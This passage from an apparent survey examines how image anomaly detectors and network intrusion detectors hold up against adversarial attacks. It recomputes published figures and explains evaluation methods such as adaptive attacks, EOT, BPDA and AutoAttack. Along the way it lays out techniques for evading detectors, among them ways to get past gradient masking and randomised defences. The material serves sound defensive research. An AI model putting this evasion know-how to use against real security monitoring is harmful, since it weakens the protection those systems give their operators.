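The detection figures also conflict. Olukola and Rahimi report an AUROC of 0.943 for telling FGSM records from clean ones. Elsewhere, they report that AMDS flags only 2.4% of FGSM records at a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean ones. With those two rates, the AUROC could be at most $0.1\times0.024+0.9\times1\approx0.90$. The conflict may arise because AMDS accepts confident predictions before it calculates the weighted sum, so many altered records never reach this check.

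On UNSW-NB15, AMDS did not improve accuracy under attack, which was 52.7% compared with 52.9% for the ordinary ensemble. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the same budget makes attacks stronger on this dataset because its records have 190 features instead of 77. With half the budget, AMDS had an advantage of 0.5 points.

Alatawi tested fifteen detectors on NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several datasets and covers twenty types of intrusion. Alatawi computed the eight attacks on one neural network and transferred them to the other detectors. Undefended detectors differed widely in robustness. Adding altered intrusions to the test set lowered recall from 0.97 to 0.65 for a random forest, but only from 0.98 to 0.87 for LightGBM, another method based on decision trees. The lower figures cover ordinary and altered intrusions together, so recall on altered ones alone was lower still.

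Alatawi's defence, AR-NIDS, is an ensemble based on LightGBM that sorts records into normal traffic, ordinary intrusions and altered intrusions. It reduced the average share of altered intrusions that passed as normal from 0.41 to 0.03. However, AR-NIDS was trained on more than 800,000 altered records, produced with the same eight attacks and the same neural network as the test records, so the result does not show how well it handles new attacks. An undefended LightGBM model would also be a more informative baseline than an average, because it let through the fewest altered intrusions of the fifteen detectors.

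### Misleading an attacker who probes the detector

Ennaji and colleagues consider attackers who cannot see inside the detector but can send it slightly different traffic and watch how it reacts. Even without seeing its decisions, they may learn something from its response time. Adaptive Feature Poisoning (AFP) tries to make these reactions misleading:

1. It records normal values for traffic features, response time and processor load.
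2. It looks for sudden changes in response time or load, which may mean that someone is probing the detector.
3. It finds the features that have moved away from their normal values, because the attacker may be varying them.
4. It adds random noise to these features before the detector reads them, with more noise for larger deviations.

The detector in the test was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Without an attack, it was 99.25% accurate and had a recall of 0.97. The table shows the results under a transfer attack, silent probing and the boundary attack. In silent probing, the attacker watches indirect signals. In the boundary attack, the attacker searches for small changes that flip a decision.

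| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, AFP | Recall, undefended | Recall, AFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Accuracy rises under every attack, but the detector catches fewer intrusions. The test data contain 1,314,720 connections, of which 143,849 are intrusions. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify all the others correctly and have an accuracy of 89.06%, the same as AFP's under silent probing.

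The boundary test has only 100 connections, and the undefended results imply that ten of them are intrusions. A detector that never raised an alarm would again match AFP's accuracy of 90%. The reported recall of 0.01 is impossible with ten intrusions, so the real value was probably zero.

The transfer attack mostly caused false alarms, since the undefended detector still caught 95% of intrusions. AFP reduced the false alarms but missed more than half of the intrusions.

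Ennaji and colleagues also report that AFP alters only 100 of the 1,314,720 connections and keeps accuracy at 99.25%, the same as without AFP. The results in the table must come from a version that alters far more traffic, because raising accuracy from 85.2% to 89.1% requires changing at least 50,000 of the detector's decisions. The study therefore does not show that AFP can protect the detector while leaving almost all traffic unchanged.

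### Added detectors for altered packet timing

Bunzel and Siwakoti keep the original intrusion detector and add two detectors that look for signs of manipulation. They defend against PANDA, an attack by Swain and colleagues that turns traffic into images so that an attacker can use FGSM.

PANDA encodes each packet as a row of 235 bits. The first 32 give the time since the previous packet, and the rest give addresses, port numbers and packet length. A window of 235 packets makes a square image, which PANDA can turn back into packets. In principle, this links feature space to problem space.

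The intrusion detector is an autoencoder trained on images of harmless traffic. It raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is above the 95th percentile of the errors on its training data, so about 5% of the training windows would set off a false alarm. PANDA alters only the 32 timing columns, which leaves addresses, ports and packet contents intact.

The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) uses the autoencoder's reconstruction. It calculates what share of the total error lies in the timing columns:

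$$S=\frac{\text{error in the 32 timing columns}}{\text{error in all 235 columns}}$$

RLD flags a window if $S$ is at least 0.160. If the errors add up to 500 and 60 of them are in the timing columns, $S$ is 0.12. An attack that adds 50 to the timing error raises $S$ to 110/550, or 0.20, so RLD flags the window. If the autoencoder reconstructs timing as badly as the rest of the image, $S$ is 32/235, or about 0.14, which is close to the threshold even without an attack.

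The gap in $S$ between clean and altered windows depends on the traffic. For cameras, $S$ averaged about 0.037 on clean windows and 0.32 on altered ones. For ARP spoofing, in which an attacker impersonates another device on the local network, the averages were about 0.12 and 0.19.

The Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency detector (FPC) uses only the timing bits. A second, small autoencoder learns to reconstruct the timing bits of clean traffic in windows of 235 packets, and FPC flags a window if its reconstruction error exceeds 0.36, the 99th percentile of the errors on clean traffic.

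The tests used UQ-IoT-IDS-2021, which contains traffic from devices such as cameras, smart speakers and televisions. The intrusions were port scanning, service detection (finding out which programs a device runs) and ARP spoofing.

| | RLD | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the altered traffic | images in memory | packets saved to a file and read back |
| Clean windows | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Altered windows | 39,058 | 1,342 |
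| Clean windows flagged | 2 | 1 |
| Altered windows missed | 111 | 19 |
| True positive rate | 0.9972 | 0.986 |

Despite its high overall detection rate, RLD caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service detection on a smart light bulb. RLD missed only 111 windows in total, so these two groups can contain at most about 150 of the 39,058 altered windows and hardly affect the overall rate. However, an attacker who altered their scans of that bulb would usually get past RLD.

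The clean windows may not represent ordinary traffic either. At least some of them seem to be intrusions before alteration, since there are exactly as many clean windows as altered ones and the clean average for ARP spoofing must come from unaltered intrusions. RLD's false-alarm rate on harmless traffic is therefore less certain than two errors in 39,058 suggests.

Saving the altered traffic to a file largely undid the attack. When the file was read back, the autoencoder's error returned almost to its value for the unaltered intrusion. Bunzel and Siwakoti explain that the file format rounds times to whole microseconds and that timestamps have to move forward.

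The image format may add to the problem. Each pixel represents a bit, which is 0 or 1, but the attack changes pixel values by 0.5 and so can turn either value into 0.5. A packet cannot contain that value, so converting the image back to packets requires rounding it. A check for values other than 0 and 1 might have detected the altered images in memory just as well as RLD did.

RLD was tested on images that may not correspond to any real packets. FPC was tested on real packets, but these had lost most of their ability to evade the intrusion detector, which might have raised an alarm even without FPC. Neither test measures how well the added detectors catch traffic that an attacker could send and that also gets past the autoencoder.

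Bunzel and Siwakoti describe two ways to combine the parts. Either the added detectors check only the traffic that the autoencoder accepts, or all parts check all traffic and the system raises an alarm if any part flags it. They do not report results for the complete system with and without the added detectors, or how many altered windows get past the autoencoder.

Both figures matter because RLD's misses may not be spread evenly. Suppose the autoencoder accepts ten of 1,000 altered windows, and RLD misses three of the 1,000. If those three are among the ten, RLD stops only 70% of the successful evasions, despite a true positive rate of 0.997. Such an overlap is plausible because Bunzel and Siwakoti suggest that RLD is less reliable when the reconstruction of altered traffic resembles that of harmless traffic. Those windows are also more likely to get past the autoencoder.

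It is unclear whether the attack hides intrusions. As printed, its formula moves the image in the direction that increases the reconstruction error, which would make the traffic look more unusual. The chart used to choose the attack's size also shows the error rising up to the chosen value of 0.5. This may be a matter of notation, because the paper defines its score as the negative of the error, but the paper doesn't report an evasion rate, which would have shown whether the attack hides intrusions.

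The attacker in these tests does not know about RLD or FPC, which Bunzel and Siwakoti name as a limitation. They also acknowledge that both detectors look for timing changes because PANDA changes only timing. FPC does not read packet lengths, so an attacker could alter those instead. If that increased the reconstruction error outside the timing columns, it would also lower RLD's score.

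## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Bunzel and Siwakoti tested their added detectors against an attacker who did not know the detectors existed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard withstanding such an attacker as a bare minimum, which gives no reason to expect that a defence will withstand later attacks. They ask developers to run adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of a defence to look for its weak points. Current practice starts from this advice, and PrincipaLS, AdvRAD and PatchShift with FeaturePurifier were all tested against adaptive attacks.

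The advice follows a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, but it must be easy to replace, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. The fresh noise that AdvRAD adds to each image meets both conditions. A fixed random number added to every score would fail the second, because an attacker could find it by comparing the scores with those from a copy of the detector.

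### How a weak defence can stop an attack

PGD uses the gradient to find small input changes that help the attack. If a defence makes the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking, PGD fails even though harmful changes still exist.

Suppose a detector's score is a single measurement, the alarm threshold is 1, and an anomaly measures 1.2. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can lower the measurement to 0.9 and avoid the alarm. The developer then adds a step that rounds the measurement to the nearest 0.1 before scoring. A tiny change to 1.2 no longer affects the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the measurement at 1.2. The detector looks perfectly robust in the test, but an attacker can still avoid the alarm by lowering the measurement to 0.9.

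A gradient can also exist but point in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. This happens with nearest-neighbour detectors, because the nearest stored vector keeps changing during the attack. In a randomised defence, the gradient changes each time the detector runs.

Adversarial training can also mask gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained on one attack may learn to mask the gradients near its training images instead of becoming robust, and a test with the same attack will then overstate its robustness. This is a concern for COBRA and RODEO, which used PGD for both training and testing.

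### Averaging over randomness

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the usual way to attack a randomised defence. At every step, the attacker runs the detector several times with different random draws and averages the gradients:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\big[\,y\,s(x;e_k)\,\big]$$

Here $s(x;e_k)$ is the anomaly score under random draw $e_k$, $K$ is the number of draws, and $y$ is $+1$ for a normal input and $-1$ for an anomaly. PGD then uses the sign of $g$ to take its step.

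If five draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2, −4 and 5 for one pixel, the average is 1, so the attack increases the pixel's value. If the attack used only one of these draws, it would have a two in five chance of moving the pixel the wrong way. Averaging 20 draws makes the random error about 4.5 times smaller than using one, but each step takes 20 times as much computation.

When a defence uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest first running the attack with the randomness fixed to one value. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. They also caution that having a huge number of possible random settings does not make a defence proportionally harder to attack, because a change to the input that works against a moderate number of settings often works against the rest.

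### Replacing a step without a usable gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps like the rounding in the example. Let $q$ be such a step and $\tilde q$ a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attack computes the score with the real step but uses the slope of the substitute for the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,s(q(x))\approx J_{\tilde q}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u s(u)\Big|_{u=q(x)}$$

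$J_{\tilde q}(x)$ is the table of slopes of $\tilde q$, which shows how each of its outputs changes with each input number.

The simplest substitute for rounding is $\tilde q(x)=x$, which has a slope of 1. PGD with steps of 0.1 then moves the measurement from 1.2 to 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and the real detector raises no alarm.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the same substitute for a purifier that changes its input only slightly. It works when DiffPure is placed in front of a separate detector, but not when the detector scores the difference between an input and its purified version. The substitute assumes that any change to the input changes the purified version by the same amount, so the difference stays constant and its gradient is zero.

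For an autoencoder like APAE, which searches for the best code at test time, treating the reconstruction as fixed gives a better approximation. In the earlier example, the decoder can produce only pairs of equal numbers, so the best reconstruction of $(1,3)$ is $(2,2)$, with a squared error of 2. With that reconstruction fixed, the slope of the error with respect to the first number is $2(1-2)=-2$, so an attacker who raises that number by 0.1 should reduce the error to about 1.8. The true value after a new search is 1.805. The approximation works because a small change to the best code barely affects the error.

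The substitute can also be a trained network, as the DistanceProbe is for the nearest-neighbour search. Lo and colleagues measured how much such a substitute can weaken an attack. They wanted to compare PrincipaLS with a quantised autoencoder, which replaces each vector of the code with the closest one from a short learned list. This step has no useful gradient, so they trained a four-layer network to imitate it. They then attacked PrincipaLS both directly and through a substitute of the same design. The table gives the AUROC under PGD.

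| Detector and gradient | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS, exact gradient | 0.706 | 0.613 | 0.246 |
| PrincipaLS, substitute | 0.816 | 0.755 | 0.325 |
| Quantised autoencoder, substitute | 0.542 | 0.588 | 0.248 |

The substitute made PrincipaLS look more robust than it was, by 0.08 to 0.14. The quantised autoencoder's true AUROC under attack is probably also lower than the table shows, and results from the DistanceProbe may be too favourable for the same reason.

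### Signs that an attack is too weak

A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so if the stronger attacker succeeds less often, its attack is working badly. The table adapts the main checks of Carlini and colleagues to anomaly scores. Each comparison assumes that the rest of the test stays the same.

| Comparison | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More steps instead of fewer | AUROC no higher | The attacker can keep the best input found so far |
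| PGD instead of FGSM | AUROC no higher | Many small steps can correct a bad first direction |
| Larger budget | AUROC no higher | Every smaller change is still allowed |
| Unlimited budget | AUROC of 0 | The attacker can swap normal and anomalous inputs |
| White-box attack instead of a transferred one | AUROC no higher | A white-box attacker can also use the transferred change |
| Gradient attack instead of one that only queries the score | AUROC usually no higher | The gradient contains more information |

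No detector can do well against an attacker who can change each pixel by up to half the brightness range, because that is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey. All images then get the same score, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a working attack with this budget must bring the AUROC down to 0.5 or lower.

Some results described earlier fail such checks, including LARAR's under PGD and FGSM and COBRA's on attacked MNIST images.

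Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether an attack has run for long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it does more damage. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but in some cases researchers needed a million. Starting the attack from at least ten random points also helps.

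Testing with random noise can show that PGD is working badly, by finding a harmful change that PGD missed. If the noise finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a billion cases.

Running more attacks helps only if they differ. BIM and PGD, both used to test SAGE, differ mainly in PGD's random start. Combining attacks input by input is also better than reporting the average for each attack. For anomaly detection, this means taking the highest score that any attack produced for each normal input and the lowest for each anomaly. The resulting AUROC cannot be higher than that of any single attack. With a randomised detector, the evaluator should score the chosen inputs again with new random draws, because the selected scores will be extreme partly by chance.

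AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced after this advice appeared, automates part of the work. It combines several gradient attacks and query-based attacks and needs no manual tuning. A second version averages over randomness. However, a ready-made set of attacks cannot account for how a new defence works, so it does not replace an attack designed for that defence.

Carlini and colleagues stress that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every check if nobody has yet thought of the attack that breaks it.

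### PrincipaLS: two extra loss terms

PrincipaLS uses only fixed matrix operations once training is over, so PGD can compute exact gradients through the whole detector. Lo and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for it. Let $r$ be the reconstruction error of the altered image, $Z$ its code before the PrincipaLS step and $\hat Z$ its code afterwards. $\hat Z_0$ is the code of the unaltered image after the same step. The two attacks maximise

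$$L_A=y\,r-\lambda_A\|\hat Z-Z\|_2,\qquad L_B=y\,r+\lambda_B\|\hat Z-\hat Z_0\|_2$$

Two attacks add terms to PGD's objective to target PrincipaLS. The first searches for an altered image whose code PrincipaLS hardly changes, so that the defence has little effect. The second tries to move the code that reaches the decoder as far as possible from its original value. The weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ control how much the added terms count, and when they are zero both attacks become ordinary PGD.

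Neither term strengthened the attack. The AUROC under attack rose steadily as the weights increased, so ordinary PGD remained the strongest of the attacks. Lo and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack on PrincipaLS is not easy to find, even with full knowledge of the defence.

Two failed attempts are weak evidence for that conclusion. The reconstruction error is already the score the attacker wants to change, and PGD uses its exact gradient. An extra term can help only if it gets the search moving again after it has stalled. Otherwise it uses part of the budget on a different goal. The second term also resembles an attack on the encoder's output, which the same researchers had found much weaker than an attack on the score. They did not show that either term strengthens an attack on any other detector, although Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack on a model known to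 be vulnerable.

Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the robustness of PrincipaLS, because the attacks used exact gradients and the results passed the basic checks. PGD did more damage than FGSM on all five datasets, and larger perturbation budgets lowered the AUROC, which reached zero when the budget was unlimited. White-box attacks also did more damage than transferred ones. With MI-FGSM, the AUROC of PrincipaLS on MNIST was 0.707 under the white-box attack and 0.866 under the transferred one, compared with 0.238 and 0.542 on MVTec AD. A better search for adversarial examples could still lower these figures somewhat.

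### APAE and AdvRAD: BPDA, averaging and AutoAttack

APAE's search is hard to differentiate because it consists of many successive gradient steps. Cao and colleagues therefore attacked APAE with BPDA as well as PGD, and did the same with AdvRAD. The table gives the average AUROC on MVTec AD in percent, for an $L_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.2.

| Detector | No attack | PGD, $L_\infty$ | BPDA, $L_\infty$ | PGD, $L_2$ | BPDA, $L_2$ |
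|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APAE | 64.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 | 61.2 | 61.2 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 89.6 |

The two attacks gave almost the same result for APAE, so there is no sign that its search protected it by hiding the gradient from PGD. This matters little, because APAE's AUROC is already 30%, meaning that it ranks most pairs of normal and anomalous inputs the wrong way round, and a stronger attack could only lower it.

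BPDA was clearly a weaker attack on AdvRAD than PGD. AdvRAD scored 88.3% under BPDA and 81.1% under PGD, and the higher figure should not count as evidence of robustness because an attacker would use PGD. AdvRAD's standard version runs its diffusion model once, and that model has ordinary gradients, so BPDA probably replaced a usable gradient with a worse one. Cao and colleagues do not specify which substitute they used.

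AdvRAD's random noise is the main obstacle for an attacker, so testing it calls for EOT. With 20 draws per step, EOT lowered the average AUROC on VisA from 81.3% to 73.9%. The drop varied widely between products, although Cao and colleagues describe the average drop as slight. For cashews, the AUROC fell from 72.4% to 51.2%, and for candles it fell from 63.3% to 46.2%, which is worse than chance. For one of the four types of circuit board, it barely changed, from 97.6% to 96.0%. Under the $L_2$ budget, EOT lowered the average only from 88.1% to 87.3%.

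AutoAttack did much more damage. Cao and colleagues ran it on four of the 15 products in MVTec AD, with the same budget of 2/255. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Product | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottles | 96.9 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| Metal grids | 99.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Toothbrushes | 95.8 | 73.6 | 65.8 |
| Wood | 95.2 | 72.3 | 64.8 |
| Average | 96.9 | 80.1 | 75.6 |

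Most of the drop appears even without averaging, so AdvRAD's high scores under PGD were due partly to a weak search and only partly to the detector's randomness.

The average of 81.1% for the whole dataset is therefore probably too high. The test does not show by how much, because all four products tested are among the six on which AdvRAD did best under PGD.

Cao and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on the other detectors, arguing that these already do worse under the weaker PGD attack. This is a fair argument for ranking AdvRAD above them, since a stronger attack could not raise their scores, but it does not make 81.1% a reliable estimate of AdvRAD's robustness.

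### PatchShift and FeaturePurifier: an adaptive attack that fell short

Khan and Krawczyk first tested their defence with an attack that did not account for it, then with one that did. The table gives the AUROC in percent with four reference photographs.

| Dataset | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 76.2 | 67.1 | −9.1 |
| MPDD | 59.4 | 55.4 | −4.0 |
| VisA | 61.8 | 62.5 | +0.7 |

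On MVTec AD, knowing about the defence helped the attacker about as much as doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255. The abstract's claim that the method holds under adaptive attack is reasonable if "holds" means that the method keeps much of its gain over the undefended detector.

On VisA, the adaptive attack must have missed harmful changes that the standard attack found, because it left the AUROC above the standard attack's 61.8%. An attacker who knows the defence can still run the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack would leave the AUROC no higher than 61.8%.

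The gap of 0.7 points may be random variation, because repeated runs of the defence on MVTec AD had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. But even if the two attacks were equally strong on VisA, the attacker would have gained nothing there from knowing the defence, compared with nine points on MVTec AD. It is more likely that the adaptive attack was not fully optimised, in which case the figures for MVTec AD and MPDD may also be too high.

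The design of the defence suggests several ways to strengthen the attack:

1. PatchShift has only 64 possible shifts (eight vertical by eight horizontal), so an attacker can average the gradient over all of them instead of relying on a random sample.
2. The median of PatchShift's eight scores is the mean of the middle two, so the gradient passes through only two of the eight versions of the image at a time. Using the mean of all eight for the gradient, as in BPDA, would give the attack more to work with.
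3. FeaturePurifier has ordinary gradients, so the attack can pass straight through it. The DistanceProbe would then need training on corrected vectors, including those of attacked images, because it is reliable only near the kind of vectors it has learned from.
4. The standard attack took 20 steps, far fewer than the 100 or 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues mention for the same budget. Doubling the number of steps would show whether 20 are enough.

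Taking the worst outcome of the standard and adaptive attacks for each photograph would also remove the odd result on VisA, with almost no extra work. Khan and Krawczyk have published their code, so other researchers can try these attacks, but such re-evaluations are uncommon. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one aimed to re-test existing defences.

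## Comparing a defended detector with an undefended one

Researchers seldom re-test each other's defences, so anyone choosing one must rely mostly on the comparison in the original paper. A complete comparison reports the AUROC of both the undefended and the defended detector, each on clean data and under attack. Both detectors must have the same architecture, training data and amount of tuning, and the attacker must have the same budget against each.

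### The four results for one defence

Mirzaei and colleagues report all four results for COBRA, which learns from normal images and distorted copies of them. They trained it once with PGD attacks and once without, and kept everything else the same. The table gives AUROC in percent on MVTec AD, with an attack budget of 2/255.

| COBRA | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training | 95.2 | 5.8 |
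| With adversarial training | 89.1 | 75.1 |

Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack by 69.3 points and lowered the clean AUROC by 6.1. Leaving out any of the four numbers would hide something:

- Without the 5.8%, nobody could tell how much of the 75.1% comes from adversarial training, because the attack might simply be weak.
- Without the 95.2%, a reader would not know that the same network can do better on clean images.
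- Without the 89.1%, the cost would again be invisible, and so would signs of a weak attack, such as an AUROC that rises under attack.
- Without the 75.1%, there would be no evidence of robustness at all.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the detector is under attack. Let $C$ be the loss on clean data, $G$ the gain under attack, and $\pi$ the share of the time that an attacker is active. The two versions have the same average AUROC when

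$$\pi=\frac{C}{C+G}$$

For MVTec AD, the undefended version has the higher average if attacks are rarer than 6.1/75.4, or about 8%. This is only a rough guide, since missing a deliberately hidden defect may do much more harm than missing an ordinary one.

| Dataset | Without adversarial training (clean / attacked) | With adversarial training (clean / attacked) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
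| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 / 1.7 | 83.7 / 62.3 | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.7 / 4.6 | 76.9 / 51.7 | 26.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.4 / 3.8 | 93.1 / 89.6 | 0.3% |
| MVTec AD | 95.2 / 5.8 | 89.1 / 75.1 | 8.1% |
| VisA | 78.1 / 2.3 | 75.2 / 73.8 | 3.9% |

The comparison should also include training time. Adversarial training increased COBRA's training time from 9 to 95 hours on MVTec AD and from 70 to 500 hours on ImageNet. The time per test image, about 4 milliseconds, should be the same for both versions because they use the same network and scoring rule.

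Comparing COBRA with and without adversarial training shows whether the training works. An operator who already runs a different detector also needs to know how much performance on clean images they would lose by switching. In the same study, PatchCore had an AUROC of 99.1% on clean MVTec AD images and 7.2% under attack. Replacing it with COBRA lowers the clean AUROC by 10.0 points, more than the 6.1 points lost by adding adversarial training to COBRA.

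Unequal tuning can also produce a gain, because developers tend to try many settings of their own method and few of the baseline. Mirzaei and colleagues tested seven settings of COBRA's filter, which rejects distorted images that still look normal, and AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 58.9% to 62.3%. Choosing the best setting from the test results could add up to 3.4 points. That hardly matters next to a gain of 60 points, but LARAR's advantage over ordinary adversarial training in intrusion detection was only 4 to 5 points.

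Random variation between training runs can be of a similar size. Khan and Krawczyk repeated each experiment three times. On MPDD with two reference photographs, their defended detector averaged an AUROC of 52.5% under attack, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. On MVTec AD with four photographs, the standard deviation was 3.1 points without the defence and 1.9 with it, so the gain of 50.4 points is clearly not due to chance.

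### Different budgets, networks and training data

Defences from different papers are harder to compare correctly. Khan and Krawczyk compare their defence with COBRA and PatchGuard in one table. The AUROC values below are again percentages for clean and attacked data.

| Defence | Network | Normal training images | Budget | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | ResNet-18 | all | 2/255 | 89.1 / 75.1 | 75.2 / 73.8 |
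| PatchGuard | vision transformer | all | 8/255 | 92.7 / 68.3 | 90.8 / 75.8 |
| PatchShift with FeaturePurifier | DINOv2, already trained | 4 | 8/255 | 97.7 / 76.2 | 89.5 / 61.8 |

On VisA, COBRA appears to be 12 points more robust than PatchShift with FeaturePurifier. But the attacker had only a quarter of the budget against COBRA. Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA at larger budgets as well:

| Budget | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
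|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.1 | 81.6 | 75.1 | 56.1 | 42.8 | 34.2 |
| VisA | 75.2 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 52.9 | 40.7 | 30.7 |

When both are attacked at 8/255, COBRA scores 31 points below PatchShift with FeaturePurifier on VisA and 42 points below it on MVTec AD. Under the unequal budgets, COBRA had scored higher on VisA, and the two had scored almost the same on MVTec AD.

The corrected comparison is still unfair to COBRA, which was trained on attacks no larger than 4/255, while FeaturePurifier was trained on attacks at the same budget as the test. The attack on COBRA also used 1,000 PGD steps with exact gradients, while the attack on FeaturePurifier used 20 steps through a substitute for the nearest-neighbour search.

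The 20 steps of PGD may have been too few. A single step of FGSM reduced the AUROC of PatchShift with FeaturePurifier on MVTec AD to 78.2%, nearly as low as the 76.2% under PGD. On MPDD, FGSM reduced the defect localisation score to 57.3%, lower than the 59.2% under PGD.

A fairer comparison would retrain COBRA at 8/255 and attack both defences with similar effort. Without retraining COBRA, Khan and Krawczyk could still have compared its result with the one they got for their own defence at 2/255 when they varied the budget.

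They state that they re-ran the other defences with 20-step PGD. But COBRA's figures probably come from its original paper, because they match the published ones to the decimal on both datasets, even though the published attack used 1,000 steps and ten random starts. PatchGuard's figures differ from the published ones.

At the same budget, PatchGuard was 7.9 points less robust on MVTec AD than PatchShift with FeaturePurifier. But the adaptive attack reduced the AUROC of PatchShift with FeaturePurifier to 67.1%, slightly below PatchGuard's 68.3%. A ranking should use each defence's lowest AUROC under any attack.

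The networks and training data differ as well. Khan and Krawczyk argue that their method outperforms COBRA because its detector is stronger, not because the attack was weaker. The attack budgets support this, but they do not show how much the defence contributes. Undefended DINOv2 already had a clean AUROC of 97.5%, so almost all of the clean advantage over COBRA comes from the network. Training data matter too. On MVTec AD, using eight reference photographs instead of one raised the robust AUROC of their defence by more than twice its lead over PatchGuard.

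### Gains that end below chance

PrincipaLS raised an autoencoder's AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.034 to 0.246. Although this is a sevenfold increase, the defended detector still scores the normal image higher than the anomaly in about three out of four pairs. This ranking is worse than random ordering, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Reporting both AUROC values alongside this 0.5 baseline makes the remaining weakness clearer than reporting the ratio.

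The choice of detector also limits what such a test can show. The autoencoder had an AUROC of only 0.550 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.577 with PrincipaLS. Even a defence that halved the damage from the attack would have left its AUROC below 0.5. MNIST is a better test because the same type of autoencoder detects anomalies well on its clean images.

A defence that raises the AUROC but leaves it below chance can still be useful if real attackers are weaker than the one in the test. Lo and colleagues varied the attack budget and found PrincipaLS more robust than no defence at every budget they tested. The most useful figure for an operator is therefore the largest budget at which the AUROC stays above 0.5.

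COBRA's results, given in steps of 1/255, show the largest attack budget at which its AUROC stays above 50%. This limit is 4/255 on MVTec AD and VisA, 3/255 on ImageNet and ISIC2018 (photographs of skin lesions), and 7/255 on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, COBRA still scores 89.1% at 8/255, the largest budget tested. Ranking datasets by this limit is easier to interpret than ranking them by AUROC at one arbitrary budget.

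### One defence, several scores

The same defence can score very differently in different papers. Mirzaei and colleagues re-tested PrincipaLS and APAE, which Lo and colleagues had tested earlier. All values are AUROC under attack, in percent.

| Defence and dataset | Lo: budget | Lo: PGD | Mirzaei: budget | Mirzaei: PGD | Mirzaei: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipaLS, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 24.6 | 4/255 | 33.2 | 29.6 |
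| PrincipaLS, MNIST | 25/255 | 70.6 | 4/255 | 83.1 | 77.3 |
| PrincipaLS, Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 61.3 | 4/255 | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| PrincipaLS, MVTec AD | 2/255 | 24.3 | 2/255 | 24.4 | not tested |
| APAE, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 9.7 | 4/255 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| APAE, MNIST | 25/255 | 10.4 | 4/255 | 34.7 | 28.6 |
| APAE, Fashion-MNIST | 16/255 | 17.4 | 4/255 | 19.5 | 12.3 |

It is unclear whether the figures in the AutoAttack column come from AutoAttack or Adaptive AutoAttack, which is a different set of attacks. The caption of the source table refers to AutoAttack, but the text around it refers to Adaptive AutoAttack.

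For PrincipaLS, the attacker's budget probably explains most of the difference. PrincipaLS scored higher in the re-test wherever the budget was smaller, and almost the same on MVTec AD, where the budgets were equal. At an equal budget, AutoAttack lowered the AUROC by 3.6 points more than PGD did. Comparing only the 24.6% under PGD with the 29.6% under AutoAttack, without considering the budgets, could make AutoAttack look like the weaker attack.

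APAE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.7% to 2.2% even though the attacker had half the budget, so the budget cannot explain the drop. Other settings must have made the attack more effective; Mirzaei and colleagues used 1,000 steps and ten random starts. The autoencoders may also differ, since Lo and colleagues used the same small network for every defence to make their comparison fair.

The number of steps and starts seems to matter for ZARND as well. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC under attack was 62.4% with 100 PGD steps in the ZARND paper and 56.0% with 1,000 in the COBRA study. Both studies used a budget of 4/255 and measured a clean AUROC of 89.7%, so the stronger attack is the most likely reason for the drop. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC under attack fell from 89.5% to 82.3%.

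In the re-test on CIFAR-10, OCSDF scored 31.3% under PGD and 26.9% under AutoAttack. These figures are not directly comparable with its certified results, because the re-test limited the change to each pixel, while the certified results use the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

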